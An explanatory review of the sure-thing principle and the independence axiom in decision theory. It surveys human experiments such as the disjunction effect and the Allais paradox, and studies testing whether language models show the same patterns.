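# Do language model agents violate the sure-thing principle when acting under uncertainty?

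## What does the sure-thing principle say?

The sure-thing principle is a rule of decision theory, the study of choice under uncertainty. It says that someone who would prefer option A to option B if an event happened, and would also prefer A if it did not, should prefer A without knowing whether the event happened. Most people accept the rule when they hear it, but since the 1950s economists and psychologists have found choices in which many people break it or a closely related rule. More recently, researchers have put the same choices to language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. These programs increasingly work as agents that run code and send messages for their users, often while some relevant event is still unknown. Whether they follow the principle matters for predicting what they will do and for assessing an argument that capable agents will behave as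 if they pursue coherent goals.

### Savage's businessman

Savage (1988), in *The sure-thing principle*, reprinted from his 1954 book *The Foundations of Statistics*, described a businessman considering buying a piece of property. The businessman believes that the outcome of the next presidential election affects how attractive the purchase is. He decides that he would buy if he knew the Republican was going to win, and that he would also buy if he knew the Democrat was going to win. So he decides to buy, although he does not know who will win. Savage conceded that people can seldom settle a decision this way, but thought that almost no other principle of choice "finds such ready acceptance".

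The principle also applies when the businessman definitely prefers buying if the Republican wins and merely has no objection to it if the Democrat wins. He should then definitely prefer buying, provided he does not regard a Republican win as virtually impossible. Decision theorists call this kind of reasoning dominance. If one option does at least as well as the other in every case, it does at least as well overall.

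### The formal postulate, P2

Liu (2017) explains in *The Sure-Thing Principle and P2* that Savage did not make this dominance form an axiom because the phrase "if he knew" would have brought undefined terms about knowledge and possibility into the theory. Those terms would have needed their own axioms. Savage wanted to start only from preferences between acts, where an act is anything that assigns a consequence to each way the world might turn out. The second of his seven postulates, P2, therefore does not mention knowledge. Under P2, if two acts have the same consequences whenever an event does not occur, the preference between them must not depend on what those shared consequences are.

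Pawitan and Lee (2021) illustrate this in *On rereading Savage* with a gambler who compares four bets on a three-horse race.

| Bet | Horse A wins | Horse B wins | Horse C wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| f | $100 | $0 | $0 |
| g | $0 | $100 | $0 |
| f′ | $100 | $0 | $100 |
| g′ | $0 | $100 | $100 |

If horse C wins, bets f and g both pay nothing, while f′ and g′ both pay $100. In the other two columns, f′ is identical to f, and g′ to g. Under P2, a gambler who prefers f to g must also prefer f′ to g′, because a win by horse C gives no reason to favour either bet within a pair.

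Pawitan and Lee regard the property story as an illustration of dominance and a poor one of P2, because the businessman compares two acts and the gambler compares four. Dominance still follows from P2 if preferences are transitive, meaning that anyone who prefers X to Y and Y to Z also prefers X to Z. Suppose the businessman meets both conditions, and add a third act, a contract under which he buys only if the Republican wins. Buying outright differs from the contract only if the Democrat wins, and he prefers to buy in that case, so he prefers buying outright to the contract. The contract differs from not buying only if the Republican wins, and he prefers to buy in that case too, so he prefers the contract to not buying. By transitivity, he prefers buying to not buying. Liu proves the general result in the same way. Anyone who violates dominance has therefore violated P2 or has intransitive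 preferences.

Whether a violation of P2 also violates dominance depends on what it means to prefer one act "given" an event. On Liu's reading, a gambler prefers f to g given that A or B wins only if the preference holds for every possible common payment on horse C. A gambler whose preference flips when that payment changes has no preference given the event, so the dominance form does not apply, and the gambler violates P2 without violating dominance. Baccelli and Hartmann (2023), in *The Sure-Thing Principle*, require only that the preference hold for at least one common payment. They prove that dominance and P2 are then equivalent for anyone with complete and transitive preferences. Grant, Kajii and Polak (1999), in *Decomposable Choice Under Uncertainty*, take a position closer to Liu's. They show that an axiom weaker than P2 is enough for splitting a decision into cases and recombining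 them.

The experiments test different forms of the principle. In the disjunction effect, people choose an option when they know that an event happened and when they know that it did not, but decline it when they do not know. *The disjunction effect does not violate the Law of Total Probability* (Gelastopoulos and Le Mens, 2024) defines the effect as a violation of the principle in its dominance form. Maurice Allais's choice problems, which use known probabilities, and Daniel Ellsberg's, which use partly unknown ones, test P2 instead. Each has two pairs of options, and the only change from one pair to the other is in a consequence that both options in a pair share. The weaker axiom of Grant and colleagues is consistent with the usual Ellsberg choices, so a model that makes those choices might still reason about the property just as the businessman did.

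### Expected utility and the independence axiom

Utility is a number for how much a decision maker values an outcome. To find the expected utility of an option, one multiplies the utility of each outcome by its probability and adds up the results:

EU(f) = Σ p(s) · u(f(s))

The sum is over the possible states of the world s, where p(s) is the probability of state s and u(f(s)) is the utility of the outcome of act f in that state. When the probabilities are the decision maker's own degrees of belief, the sum is a subjective expected utility.

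Anyone who always picks the option with the higher expected utility obeys P2, because the shared consequence cancels. In the horse race, the expected utility of f minus that of g is (p(A) − p(B)) · (u($100) − u($0)). The expected utility of f′ minus that of g′ is the same, because the term for horse C cancels in both cases.

P2 alone does not guarantee that a person maximizes expected utility. Savage's theorem combines it with six other postulates, though the third later turned out to be redundant given the rest. As Pawitan and Lee explain, a person's preferences satisfy all seven if and only if some probability measure and some bounded utility function exist such that the person always prefers the act with the higher expected utility. The person need not calculate anything or even be aware of having such a function. If the descriptions of the outcomes include everything the person cares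 about, a breach of P2 cannot be explained by unusual tastes, because no choice of utilities and probabilities will reproduce those preferences.

The independence axiom is the counterpart of P2 for problems where the probabilities are given, as they are in roulette. Its objects are lotteries, which are lists of outcomes with their probabilities. Mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery in the same proportion should not change which of the two a person prefers. In symbols, if P is at least as good as P′, then for any lottery Q and any λ between 0 and 1,

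λP + (1 − λ)Q is at least as good as λP′ + (1 − λ)Q.

Suppose the three horses have known chances of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. Let P be a 40% chance of $100, and P′ a 60% chance of $100. Bet f is then an even mixture of P and a certain $0, which gives a 20% chance of $100. Bet g is the same mixture with P′ in place of P, which gives a 30% chance. Replacing the certain $0 with a certain $100 turns f into f′, with a 70% chance, and g into g′, with an 80% chance. The certain amount is Q in the independence axiom, so changing Q corresponds to changing horse C's column in P2.

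In *The Invention of the Independence Condition for Preferences*, Fishburn and Wakker prove that P2 and independence are equivalent for given probabilities. Besides some technical assumptions, their proof assumes that a person counts two acts as equally good whenever they produce the same lottery. Someone who values money more if a particular horse wins violates this assumption, and can satisfy P2 while violating independence. The assumption may not hold for language models either, because a model may respond differently to the same gamble when it is described by a table of ticket numbers than when it is described by a list of percentages.

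### When the act changes the event

The principle has a restriction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* opens with a student deciding whether to study for an exam. He reasons that studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass or fail, and concludes that he should not study.

With numbers the mistake is plain. Let a pass be worth 10 and a fail 0, and let revision cost 1.

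| | Pass | Fail |
|---|---|---|
| Skip revision | 10 | 0 |
| Revise | 9 | −1 |

Skipping is better by 1 in both columns. But suppose revising raises the chance of passing from 0.3 to 0.9. Skipping is then worth 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 0 = 3, and revising is worth 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × (−1) = 8. The student compared the options within each column and ignored how his choice affects his chance of passing.

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey turned Savage's own story into a case of this kind. The abstract of his paper *The Sure Thing Principle* (1982) states that the principle is acceptable only if suitably qualified, and Pearl (2016) retells the example in *The Sure-Thing Principle*. In this version, the election is for mayor, and the businessman thinks that buying the property would improve the Democrat's chances. He also expects this Democrat to be a disaster for the city whether or not he buys. Buying after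 the election is a good deal whoever wins, but buying before it may be a terrible one because it could help the Democrat win.

Jeffrey's remedy was to apply the principle only where states are independent of acts. Pearl, a computer scientist known for work on causal reasoning, considers this "overkill", because it also rules out cases where an act and an event are merely correlated. Patients who choose their own treatment are an example, since men may choose it more often than women although the treatment changes nobody's sex. Pearl's version asks only that the act should not cause a change in the event's probability. For acts f and g and an event B, the condition is

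P(B | do(f)) = P(B | do(g)),

where "do" marks an act that someone performs, as opposed to one that an observer merely learns about. Under this condition the expected utility of each act is an average over the same cases with the same weights, so an act that is better in every case has to be better on average. The student fails the condition, with 0.3 on one side and 0.9 on the other.

The same condition excludes a counterexample by the mathematician Colin Blyth. Suppose that, in a set of records, smokers do better than non-smokers among men and among women, but worse in the two groups combined. This reversal can occur when the proportion of men differs between smokers and non-smokers. A player can bet on the success of a randomly drawn smoker or of a randomly drawn non-smoker. The player should bet on the smoker if told the person's sex, whichever it is, but on the non-smoker if told nothing.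 According to Pearl, Blyth recalled that the game worried Savage at first, and that Savage later denied it was a counterexample. Pearl argues that it refutes the unqualified principle but not the causal version, which doesn't apply because choosing which group to draw from changes the chance that the person is a man.

Jeffrey's restriction and Pearl's can give different results in the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by not cooperating, whatever the other does, although both do better if both cooperate than if neither does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a version between psychological twins, who know that they think alike. One twin's choice is strong evidence about the other's but has no influence on it. Pearl's condition therefore holds, and under his restriction the principle implies not cooperating, but Jeffrey's condition fails, so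 under his restriction the principle does not apply. Philosophers still disagree about cases like this, and a language model that plays against a copy of itself is close to being in one, so it would be rash to score cooperation there as a plain error.

### How language models make choices

A language model writes its answer one small piece at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next piece, and the software usually picks one at random according to those probabilities, so the same question can produce "buy" on one run and "do not buy" on the next. Researchers therefore send the same prompt many times and report a choice rate, the share of runs in which the model picks a given option. Lowering a setting called temperature makes the answers more consistent, but it can also make a near-tie look like a firm preference.

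The sure-thing principle is about preferences, so it is a little awkward to apply to choice rates. Suppose a model buys the property in 80 of 100 runs when the prompt names a Republican winner, in 80 of 100 when it names a Democrat, and in 50 of 100 when it leaves the winner open. This looks like a disjunction effect, but no single run contains an inconsistency. Separate runs share no memory unless someone copies earlier text into the prompt or the product stores notes between conversations. Without that memory, the model cannot notice the conflict and correct it, as a person answering all three questions in one sitting might.

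The type of model also matters. A plain chat model starts answering straight away, whereas a reasoning model is trained to write out intermediate steps first, which may include an explicit expected utility calculation. A language model agent takes a series of actions, such as running programs or searching the web, and sees the result of each before choosing the next. Many of these actions change the probabilities of the events the agent is uncertain about. Suppose a coding agent is deciding whether to keep debugging before a final test. More debugging is wasted time if the program is going to pass, and also if it is going to fail. An agent that keeps debugging still doesn't violate the sure-thing principle, because debugging can make the program more likely to pass, just as revising can make the student more likely to pass.

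## Do models show the disjunction effect?

The psychologists Amos Tversky and Eldar Shafir named the disjunction effect in 1992, in a paper whose experiments researchers still repeat. In the best known experiment, people imagined that they had just played a gamble with an even chance of winning $200 or losing $100, and said whether they would play it again. In one version, each person was asked about only one situation, which was a win, a loss, or an unknown outcome. Gelastopoulos and Le Mens report that 69% would play again after a win and 57% after a loss, but only 38% would play again without knowing the outcome.

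Tversky and Shafir explained the drop by arguing that a winner can afford to lose and a loser wants the money back, but someone who does not know the result has neither reason in mind. They found a similar pattern among students who imagined that they had just sat an exam and could book a cheap holiday in Hawaii. Most would book if they had passed, and most would book if they had failed. According to *Quantum Operation of Affective Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a paper on mathematical models of emotion and choice, most students who did not know their result gave up the holiday. The students could also pay a small fee to keep the offer open until the result came out, and many who did not know their result chose to, although the fee is wasted if a student would book either way.

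In a second paper from 1992, Shafir and Tversky used the Prisoner's Dilemma and called the uncooperative choice "competing". *HumanStudy-Bench* (Liu, Shang and colleagues, 2026), a collection of published experiments rebuilt for language models, describes the design. Eighty Princeton students played 40 one-shot games, including six Dilemmas in three versions each. The student knew that the other player had competed, knew that the other player had cooperated, or did not know the other player's move. This produced 444 triads, each made up of one student's answers to all three versions of the same Dilemma. Students competed 97% of the time when they knew the other player had competed, 84% when they knew the other player had cooperated, and only 63% when they did not know the other player's move.

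The disjunction effect has replicated less well in the gamble than in the holiday problem. Kühberger, Komunska and Perner (2001) repeated the gamble and did not find the effect. Ziano and colleagues (2021) found it in the holiday problem but not in the gamble. A language model that plays the second gamble at the same rate in all three situations may therefore be behaving much like most people.

### What group rates can prove

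The share of a group that plays again can drop when the first result is unknown, even if nobody in the group is inconsistent. Gelastopoulos and Le Mens imagine a population in which half the people would play again only if they knew they had won, and the other half only if they knew they had lost. The rate is then 50% after a known win, 50% after a known loss, and 0% when nobody knows the result. Nobody has violated the sure-thing principle, because nobody would play again both after a known win and after a known loss.

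Some drops are too large for this explanation. Let a and b be the shares of people who choose an option in the two known conditions, and u the share who choose it when the event is unknown. At most 1 − a decline it in one known condition and at most 1 − b in the other. Even if these are entirely different people, at least a + b − 1 of the population choose the option in both. The principle binds exactly these people to choose it in the unknown condition too, so if everyone obeys it,

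u ≥ a + b − 1.

The same argument applied to declining the option gives an upper limit, u ≤ a + b. Gelastopoulos and Le Mens also prove that any rates within the two limits could have come from a population of perfectly consistent people, so group rates alone can show a violation only when they fall outside those limits.

For the gamble, the floor is 69% + 57% − 100% = 26%. The observed rate of 38% is above it, so these rates do not prove a violation. The holiday rates are even weaker evidence. *Quantum Operation of Affective Artificial Intelligence* gives an average booking rate of 55.5% across the two known results, so the floor is only 2 × 55.5% − 100% = 11%.

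In a better test of the gamble, the same 98 people answered all three questions. Twenty-six would play again after a win and after a loss but not when they did not know the outcome, and another 4 would play only when they did not know it. So 30 of the 98 gave inconsistent answers, although the group's rates were again within the limits.

In the Dilemma, by contrast, players must have competed in both known conditions in at least 97% + 84% − 100% = 81% of the triads, yet they competed in the unknown condition in only 63%. So in at least 18% of the triads, or about 80 of the 444, they competed in both known conditions but cooperated in the unknown one. Gelastopoulos and Le Mens list this experiment among those whose interpretation needs another look, but by their own bound, these rates are enough to show that some triads were inconsistent.

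Some researchers explain the Dilemma results more radically, with models of decision making that borrow the mathematics of quantum theory. If every player in the unknown condition expects one move or the other, the overall rate of competing should be an average of 84% and 97%, but the observed 63% is below both. In the quantum models, such averages can fail. Nasu and Maruyama (2026) reply in *Modeling the Disjunction Effect within Classical Probability* that this calculation treats every player as certain of the other's move. Their model also includes players who are unsure. For example, if 10% of players are sure the other will compete, 10% are sure the other will cooperate, and the other 80% are unsure and compete 56% of the time, the overall rate is 0.1 × 97% + 0.1 × 84% + 0.8 × 56%, or about 63%.

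Nasu and Maruyama prove that a model of this kind can reproduce any three rates strictly between 0 and 1. Tull and Ozawa (2026), in *Quantum-like Cognition in Process Theories*, reach a similar result for sequences of decisions, using ordinary probability and assuming that making a decision can change a person's state of mind. Both results weaken the case for quantum models, but they do not make the choices consistent with the sure-thing principle. Many of the unsure players in the example cooperate because they do not know the other player's move, and would compete if they knew it, whatever it was. A model that can fit every possible set of rates also does not predict any particular set.

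### Rates from independent runs

Separate runs of a language model are independent, so a researcher who groups them into triads, as if each triad were one person's answers in the three conditions, will find violations that are only noise. Suppose a model competes in 90% of runs in every condition. About 8% of randomly assembled triads (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1) will then show competing in both known conditions and cooperating in the unknown one, even though uncertainty has no effect on how often the model competes.

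The bound avoids this problem. If random slips lower all three rates to 90%, the floor falls to 80%, and the model's 90% rate when the outcome is unknown stays above it. If that rate is below the floor, no fixed mixture of consistent ways of playing could have produced the model's runs. In the previous section's example, a model bought a property in 80% of runs for each known election winner and in 50% when the winner was unknown. The floor there is 60%, so the model's behaviour as a whole is inconsistent.

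Another approach treats the model's most frequent choice in each condition as its preference, but this can give the opposite result from the floor. A model with the students' rates in the Dilemma mostly competes in all three conditions, so the majority test finds no violation, even though the model falls below the floor. A model with the rates from the gamble switches from mostly playing to mostly declining, so the majority test finds a violation, even though the model stays above the floor. The majority test is also unreliable near 50%, where a small change in a rate reverses the supposed preference. The floor is the safer standard for claiming a violation.

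A researcher can also put all three questions in one prompt, so that each run yields a true triad of answers. But the model then sees the questions together and may make its answers agree. The students in Shafir and Tversky's study saw the three versions of a Prisoner's Dilemma scattered among other games, which made the connection harder to notice.

### Direct tests on language models

There are very few direct tests, and most of them ask the model to imitate a person. The most informative is by Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing LLMs with Cognitive-Affective Personality Inference for Simulating Human Social-Psychological Behavior*. They gave Shafir and Tversky's Dilemma to four models (Gemini 3 Flash, Qwen 3.5-max, GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek V3.2) in order to see how closely simulated participants match the original students. A worked example in their paper has these payoffs,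 with the model's own points first:

| | Other cooperates | Other competes |
|---|---|---|
| Model cooperates | 75, 75 | 25, 85 |
| Model competes | 85, 25 | 30, 30 |

Most of the prompts give the model an identity, such as an age, gender and education, or a short life story. In SPIN, the method Deng and colleagues propose, the model turns this identity into a personality profile, works out how such a person would react to the situation, and then chooses. Only the "blank" prompt has no identity. In it, the model reads that it is taking part in a psychology experiment and is asked for a concise answer. This prompt comes closest to letting the model choose for itself.

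Deng and colleagues publish scores for similarity to the students, but show cooperation rates only for SPIN and a variant of it, in a chart. The rates can still be partly reconstructed from the scores. The Dilemma score is the average of six parts. Three compare the cooperation rates with the students' 37% (other's move unknown), 16% (known cooperator) and 3% (known competitor). Two compare the differences between conditions, and one checks whether the conditions rank in the same order by cooperation rate. A player who never cooperates scores 0.63, 0.84 and 0.97 for the rates, 0.83 and 0.895 for the differences, and 0 for the order, which averages to 0.694.

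GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3 Flash most likely competed in all three conditions, and so showed no disjunction effect. With the blank prompt, both scored exactly 0.694, which is what this pattern would produce, though other patterns can produce it too. A second task, in which the player can pay a small fee to learn the other's move before choosing, also suggests that they always competed. Most of the original students paid. The two models' rates of paying differed from the students' by 70 and 77 percentage points, so the models seldom paid. A player who plans to compete whatever the other does has no use for the information. The blank-prompt scores of DeepSeek V3.2 (0.813) and Qwen 3.5-max (0.644) fit too many patterns to show whether those models had the effect.

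Gemini 3 Flash's score rose to 0.913 when it played a student through SPIN. A player can score above 0.892 only by cooperating more often when the other's move is unknown than in either known condition, so the simulated students must have done this, as the real ones did. The score does not show whether they did so often enough to breach the bound. In any case, reproducing the effect on request shows that the model can imitate students, but it is weak evidence about what the model would choose when not imitating anyone.

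Simulated people can also depart from the human pattern without violating the principle. In the worked example, the model plays a young woman who cooperates when the other's move is unknown, competes against a known competitor and cooperates with a known cooperator. The principle doesn't constrain her choice in the unknown condition, because her choice differs between the two known conditions. Deng and colleagues report that SPIN's simulated players in general almost never cooperated with a known competitor but cooperated with a known cooperator more often than the students did. This reciprocity raises the highest cooperation rate that the principle allows in the unknown condition, which makes a violation harder to detect from rates.

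*HumanStudy-Bench*, from which Deng and colleagues took their materials, covers more models but provides less evidence about the effect. Liu and colleagues tested ten models with four kinds of prompt, one of which gave the model no identity. They measured the probability that a model's data and the human data support the same conclusion, and averaged it over four strategic experiments, including Shafir and Tversky's Prisoner's Dilemma. The averages for individual models ranged from 0.27 to 0.49, where 1 is full agreement. The other three experiments involve guessing games, bargaining and trust, so the averages do not isolate the Prisoner's Dilemma. A low score would not be a fault here anyway, because a model that obeyed the sure-thing principle perfectly would not reproduce the human effect.

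*A Pilot Evaluation of ChatGPT and DALL-E 2 on Decision Making* (2023) tested whether ChatGPT could apply the sure-thing principle to someone else's preferences. The researchers told ChatGPT which of two bets they preferred, where both bets included the same chance of winning the same item. They then replaced that item in both bets and asked which bet they would now prefer. Under the principle, the preference should not change. ChatGPT reasoned incorrectly and gave the wrong answer to one prompt, and its answer to the other was ambiguous. Because the prompts changed an item common to both bets, they tested Savage's postulate P2, not the disjunction effect. Two prompts to a chatbot from early 2023 are also weak evidence about current models.

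The direct evidence on models that are not role-playing a person therefore comes mainly from one game and four models, two of which probably showed no effect. None of these studies has a model make its own choice in the gamble or holiday problem, and none includes the strongest current models.

### When cooperation is not a violation

Even if a model competed clearly less often when it did not know the other player's move, it would not necessarily violate the sure-thing principle, which applies only if the choice does not affect the uncertain event. This is difficult to judge when a model plays against a copy of itself, which is like the Prisoner's Dilemma between psychological twins.

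With the payoffs in the table, this can produce the same choices as a disjunction effect. Let q be the probability that the other player makes the same choice as the model. If the model treats its own choice as evidence, cooperating is worth 75q + 25(1 − q) points and competing is worth 30q + 85(1 − q), so cooperating is better when q is above 4/7, or about 57%. Once the model knows the other player's move, its own choice is no longer evidence about that move, and competing is better by 10 points if the other player cooperated and by 5 if they competed. A model that maximises expected points in this way therefore competes in both known conditions and, if q is above 4/7, cooperates in the unknown one.

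As with the twins, this violates the principle under Pearl's restriction, but under Jeffrey's the principle does not apply. Copies of a model may answer differently, but if a model nearly always gives the same answer to a given prompt, its answer is good evidence of how a copy will answer.

Shafir and Tversky's version of Newcomb's problem, a standard puzzle in decision theory, raises the same issue without a second player. Box A contains 20 points. Box B contains 250 points if a computer program has predicted that the player will take only Box B, and nothing otherwise. In Deng and colleagues' version, previous players who took only Box B had found the 250 points 92% of the time, and those who took both boxes had found them 17% of the time. Taking both boxes yields 20 more points whatever Box B contains. Based on those percentages, however, the expected score is 0.92 × 250 = 230 points for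 taking only Box B and 20 + 0.17 × 250 = 62.5 points for taking both.

About 65% of the original students took only Box B, so a model that always does so would score 0.650 for similarity to them. Gemini 3 Flash scored exactly that with all six kinds of prompt, as did DeepSeek V3.2 with the blank prompt. Qwen 3.5-max's score of 0.625 corresponds to taking only Box B in 27.5% of cases. Gemini 3 Flash therefore probably always competed against another player and always took only Box B when facing a predictor. These choices are consistent if the model treated its own choice as evidence when the problem described a record of accurate predictions, but not when the other player was a stranger. On Pearl's reading, taking only Box B still violates the sure-thing principle.

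In the worked example from Deng and colleagues, the model's notes refer to the opponent only as the "other player". A model that knows only this might assume that the opponent is a person, a copy of itself or some other program, and each assumption implies a different value of q. To interpret cooperation as a disjunction effect, an experimenter should therefore tell the model who the other player is and make that player's choice independent of the model's.

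### The disjunction fallacy is a different error

The disjunction effect is easy to confuse with the disjunction fallacy, which is the mistake of judging "A or B" to be less likely than A or less likely than B. "A or B" can't be less likely than either one, because it is true whenever either is true.

*Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5* (Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills, 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5 for this error. It used questions about the 2020 US presidential election from an earlier study of American participants, such as how likely it was that Trump would win Nevada or Biden would win Georgia. GPT-5 answered 78 questions in each of 553 sessions. In each session, the researchers gave it the age, gender, education and home state of one human participant and asked for its first impressions. They also let it see only its seven most recent answers, to approximate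 human working memory.

GPT-5 committed the fallacy in 18.7% of its judgments of "A or B", compared with 57.5% for people. The human errors were also more severe. In about 40% of them, people rated "A or B" as less likely than A and also less likely than B, compared with 0.5% of GPT-5's errors. Imannezhad and colleagues conclude that GPT-5's probability judgments are much more coherent than those of untrained people. The model was playing a person and giving quick estimates, so its error rate could well be different when it answers as itself.

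These figures do not show how often GPT-5 would break the sure-thing principle. Someone can correctly give a win and a loss a 50% chance each and still accept a second gamble after either result but refuse it before knowing the result. And someone who misjudges the probability of "A or B" may never face a choice in which the mistake matters.

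## Do models make the choices of the Allais paradox?

In 1953 the French economist Maurice Allais published a pair of choices as a challenge to expected utility theory. In Savage's version, a person chooses between options A and B before drawing one of 100 numbered tickets. The person then makes a separate choice between C and D.

| Option | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
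| A | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| B | $0 | $5 million | $1 million |
| C | $1 million | $1 million | $0 |
| D | $0 | $5 million | $0 |

Many people choose A, which pays $1 million for certain, and then D, because a 10% chance of $5 million looks much better than an 11% chance of $1 million. But A and B pay the same as each other on tickets 12 to 100, as do C and D. On the other eleven tickets, C pays the same as A, and D the same as B. Under P2, anyone who prefers A to B must therefore prefer C to D.

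The same conflict appears in expected utilities. Preferring A to B means that

u(1m) > 0.01u(0) + 0.10u(5m) + 0.89u(1m),

and subtracting 0.89u(1m) from both sides leaves

0.11u(1m) > 0.10u(5m) + 0.01u(0).

Preferring D to C means that

0.10u(5m) + 0.90u(0) > 0.11u(1m) + 0.89u(0),

and subtracting 0.89u(0) leaves

0.10u(5m) + 0.01u(0) > 0.11u(1m),

which is the reverse. No utility function satisfies both, however much or little the person likes risk. Choosing A and C is consistent, and so is choosing B and D.

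Economists call this the common-consequence version. Savage admitted that he at first preferred A and D, but changed his mind after laying the choices out by ticket, which makes the shared column easy to see.

In the common-ratio version, a person first chooses between $3,000 for certain and an 80% chance of $4,000, and then between a 25% chance of $3,000 and a 20% chance of $4,000. Each option in the second pair is equivalent to a 25% chance of getting the corresponding option in the first pair and a 75% chance of getting nothing. If the utility of nothing is set to 0, taking the certain $3,000 implies that u(3,000) > 0.8u(4,000). Multiplying by 0.25 gives 0.25u(3,000) > 0.20u(4,000), so the person should also take the 25% chance of $3,000. However, many people switch to the 20% chance of $4,000.

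*Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026) describes an analysis by the philosopher Isaac Levi in which these choices may not violate independence, because the person choosing cannot compare some pairs of options. Someone with no settled preference between A and B, or between C and D, can pick A and D and still satisfy independence. What fails in that case is a different assumption of expected utility theory, that any two options can be ranked. We can't tell from the choices alone which assumption failed.

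### How often people show the pattern

Tversky and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman gave the common-ratio version to 95 people for their 1979 paper *Prospect Theory*, with amounts in Israeli pounds. In the earlier pair, 80% took the certain 3,000. In the later pair, 65% took the 20% chance of 4,000. Kahneman and Tversky called this the certainty effect. They proposed that people do not weigh outcomes by their stated probabilities, and that a fall from 100% to 80% matters more to them than a fall from 25% to 20%, although both are falls of a fifth. *How does decision-making change during challenging times?* reports that a large replication by Ruggeri and colleagues reproduced the 1979 choices between sure and probable amounts. In the paper's own experiments, which took place in unusually uncertain periods, participants leaned towards sure amounts even more.

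Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Twin-2K-500*, tested the Allais problem on 2,058 American adults, each of whom saw only one of the two pairs. The Allais pattern appeared, and appeared again when the same people answered the same question a few weeks later. Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, report rates of 69.2% for option A and 57.2% for option D in this sample.

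Group rates are stronger evidence here than they were for the disjunction effect, where a large drop could come from a population of consistent people. If everyone has a definite preference in each pair and obeys independence, the people who choose A are exactly those who would choose C, so the share taking the safer option must be the same in both pairs. If a is the share choosing A and d is the share choosing D, then a + d − 1 equals the share of people with the Allais pattern (A and D) minus the share with the opposite pattern (B and C). In the American sample this is 69.2% + 57.2% − 100% = 26.4%, so at least about a quarter of the population would show the Allais pattern if asked both questions. Random error can also make the two rates differ, particularly in the common-ratio version.

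### GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and a benchmark with the wrong axiom

In 2023, *A Simple Test of Expected Utility Theory with GPT* tested text-davinci-003, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3.5, on the Allais paradox. The model violated independence, but in the opposite direction to people. Only two combinations of choices violate the axiom, so the model must have leaned towards the riskier option when a sure amount was available and towards the safer one when it was not. This is evidence against the idea that models violate independence only because they have learned human habits from their training text.

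A year later, *Decision-Making Paradoxes in Humans vs Machines* reported that GPT-4 chose consistently in both the common-consequence and common-ratio versions, though it failed on the Ellsberg paradox. These results come from two old models. A consistent pair of choices could also result from maximising expected utility, always taking the safer option, or recognising a famous puzzle.

*STEER* (Raman, Amouyal and colleagues, 2024) tested 14 models, from Llama 7B to GPT-4 Turbo, on many skills that an economically rational agent should have. One of these, "independence over lotteries", is defined as keeping the same preference between two lotteries when a third is added. Economists usually call this independence of irrelevant alternatives, and it is different from the independence axiom. A person can satisfy it and still make the Allais choices. For example, someone who scores each lottery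 using distorted probabilities and always picks the highest score may make the Allais choices, but adding a third lottery will never change their preference between the first two.

*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) tested open-weight and frontier models on choices between portfolios. The models did worst overall on the axiom of independence of irrelevant alternatives. They consistently respected stochastic dominance, the rule that one should not choose a lottery if another offers a better chance of reaching every level of payoff. Neither result shows whether the models would make the Allais choices.

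STEER has a separate element on avoiding the certainty effect, which is closer to the Allais paradox. But every STEER question has exactly one correct answer, and where the axioms allow several, Raman and colleagues generally choose the one that fits a linear utility for money. A model that prefers A to B and C to D obeys independence, but it could still lose marks for being averse to risk.

### Human-like preferences in larger models

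Bini, Cong and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, compared twelve models. They took a large model, a smaller one of the same generation and an older one from each of the GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama families. They asked sixteen questions from psychology experiments, 100 times each, at a temperature of 0.5. When an experiment compares a person's answers to several questions, they put those questions in one prompt and told the model to treat each scenario separately.

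Larger and newer models gave more rational answers to the ten questions about beliefs, such as whether a run of heads makes tails more likely. On the six questions about preferences, newer models across all four families were significantly less rational and more human-like than older ones. For example, Claude 3 Opus gave mostly human-like answers to four of the six, the smaller Claude 3 Haiku to three, and the older Claude 2 to one. Larger models were also significantly less rational than smaller ones, but their increase in human-like answers was not statistically significant. The two measures can differ because an irrational answer is not always the usual human one. Bini and colleagues suggest that training on human feedback may explain part of the trend on preference questions, but they did not test this.

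None of the six preference questions is an Allais pair, so a human-like answer to one of them need not violate independence. In one question, the model has received $1,000 and chooses between a sure $500 more and an even chance of $1,000 more. In another, it has received $2,000 and chooses between a sure loss of $500 and an even chance of losing $1,000. Both questions offer a final total of $1,500 for certain, or an even chance of $1,000 or $2,000. GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro gave the usual human answer in all 100 runs, taking the sure gain but gambling over the loss. Llama 3 70B took the sure option in both questions. The human answer conflicts with expected utility over total wealth, but someone who cares about gains and losses instead of totals could give it and still satisfy independence over lotteries of gains and losses.

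Another question is relevant to the Allais paradox because it tests probability weighting, the part of Kahneman and Tversky's theory that explains the certainty effect. None of the four large models gave the human-like combination of answers in any run. GPT-4 answered rationally in 92% of runs and Llama 3 70B in 28%. Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro always gave combinations that were neither rational nor typical of people. The finding that larger models have more human-like preferences is therefore little reason to expect them to show the Allais pattern.

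Bini and colleagues also tried to correct the models. Asking a model to think of itself as a rational investor who uses expected utility raised the share of rational answers to preference questions by 4.3 percentage points, averaged over the twelve models. Asking it to act as a real-world retail investor lowered the share by 3.9 points. On the three questions drawn from prospect theory, adding a four-step procedure for calculating expected utility did not help. Adding a summary of Kahneman and Tversky's findings, with a warning not to make the same mistakes, lowered the share of rational answers by about 29 points. These models date from 2022 to 2024, and the strongest models of late 2026 may respond differently.

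### Models that answer as survey participants

The most direct recent evidence comes from "digital twins", models asked to answer survey questions as a particular real person would. Toubia and colleagues gave GPT-4.1-mini each participant's answers to hundreds of other questions and asked it to predict that person's choice in the Allais problem. Every twin chose the option with lower risk and lower reward, whichever pair it saw. The twins' choices were therefore consistent with independence, but they did not match those of the real participants, who were split in both pairs.

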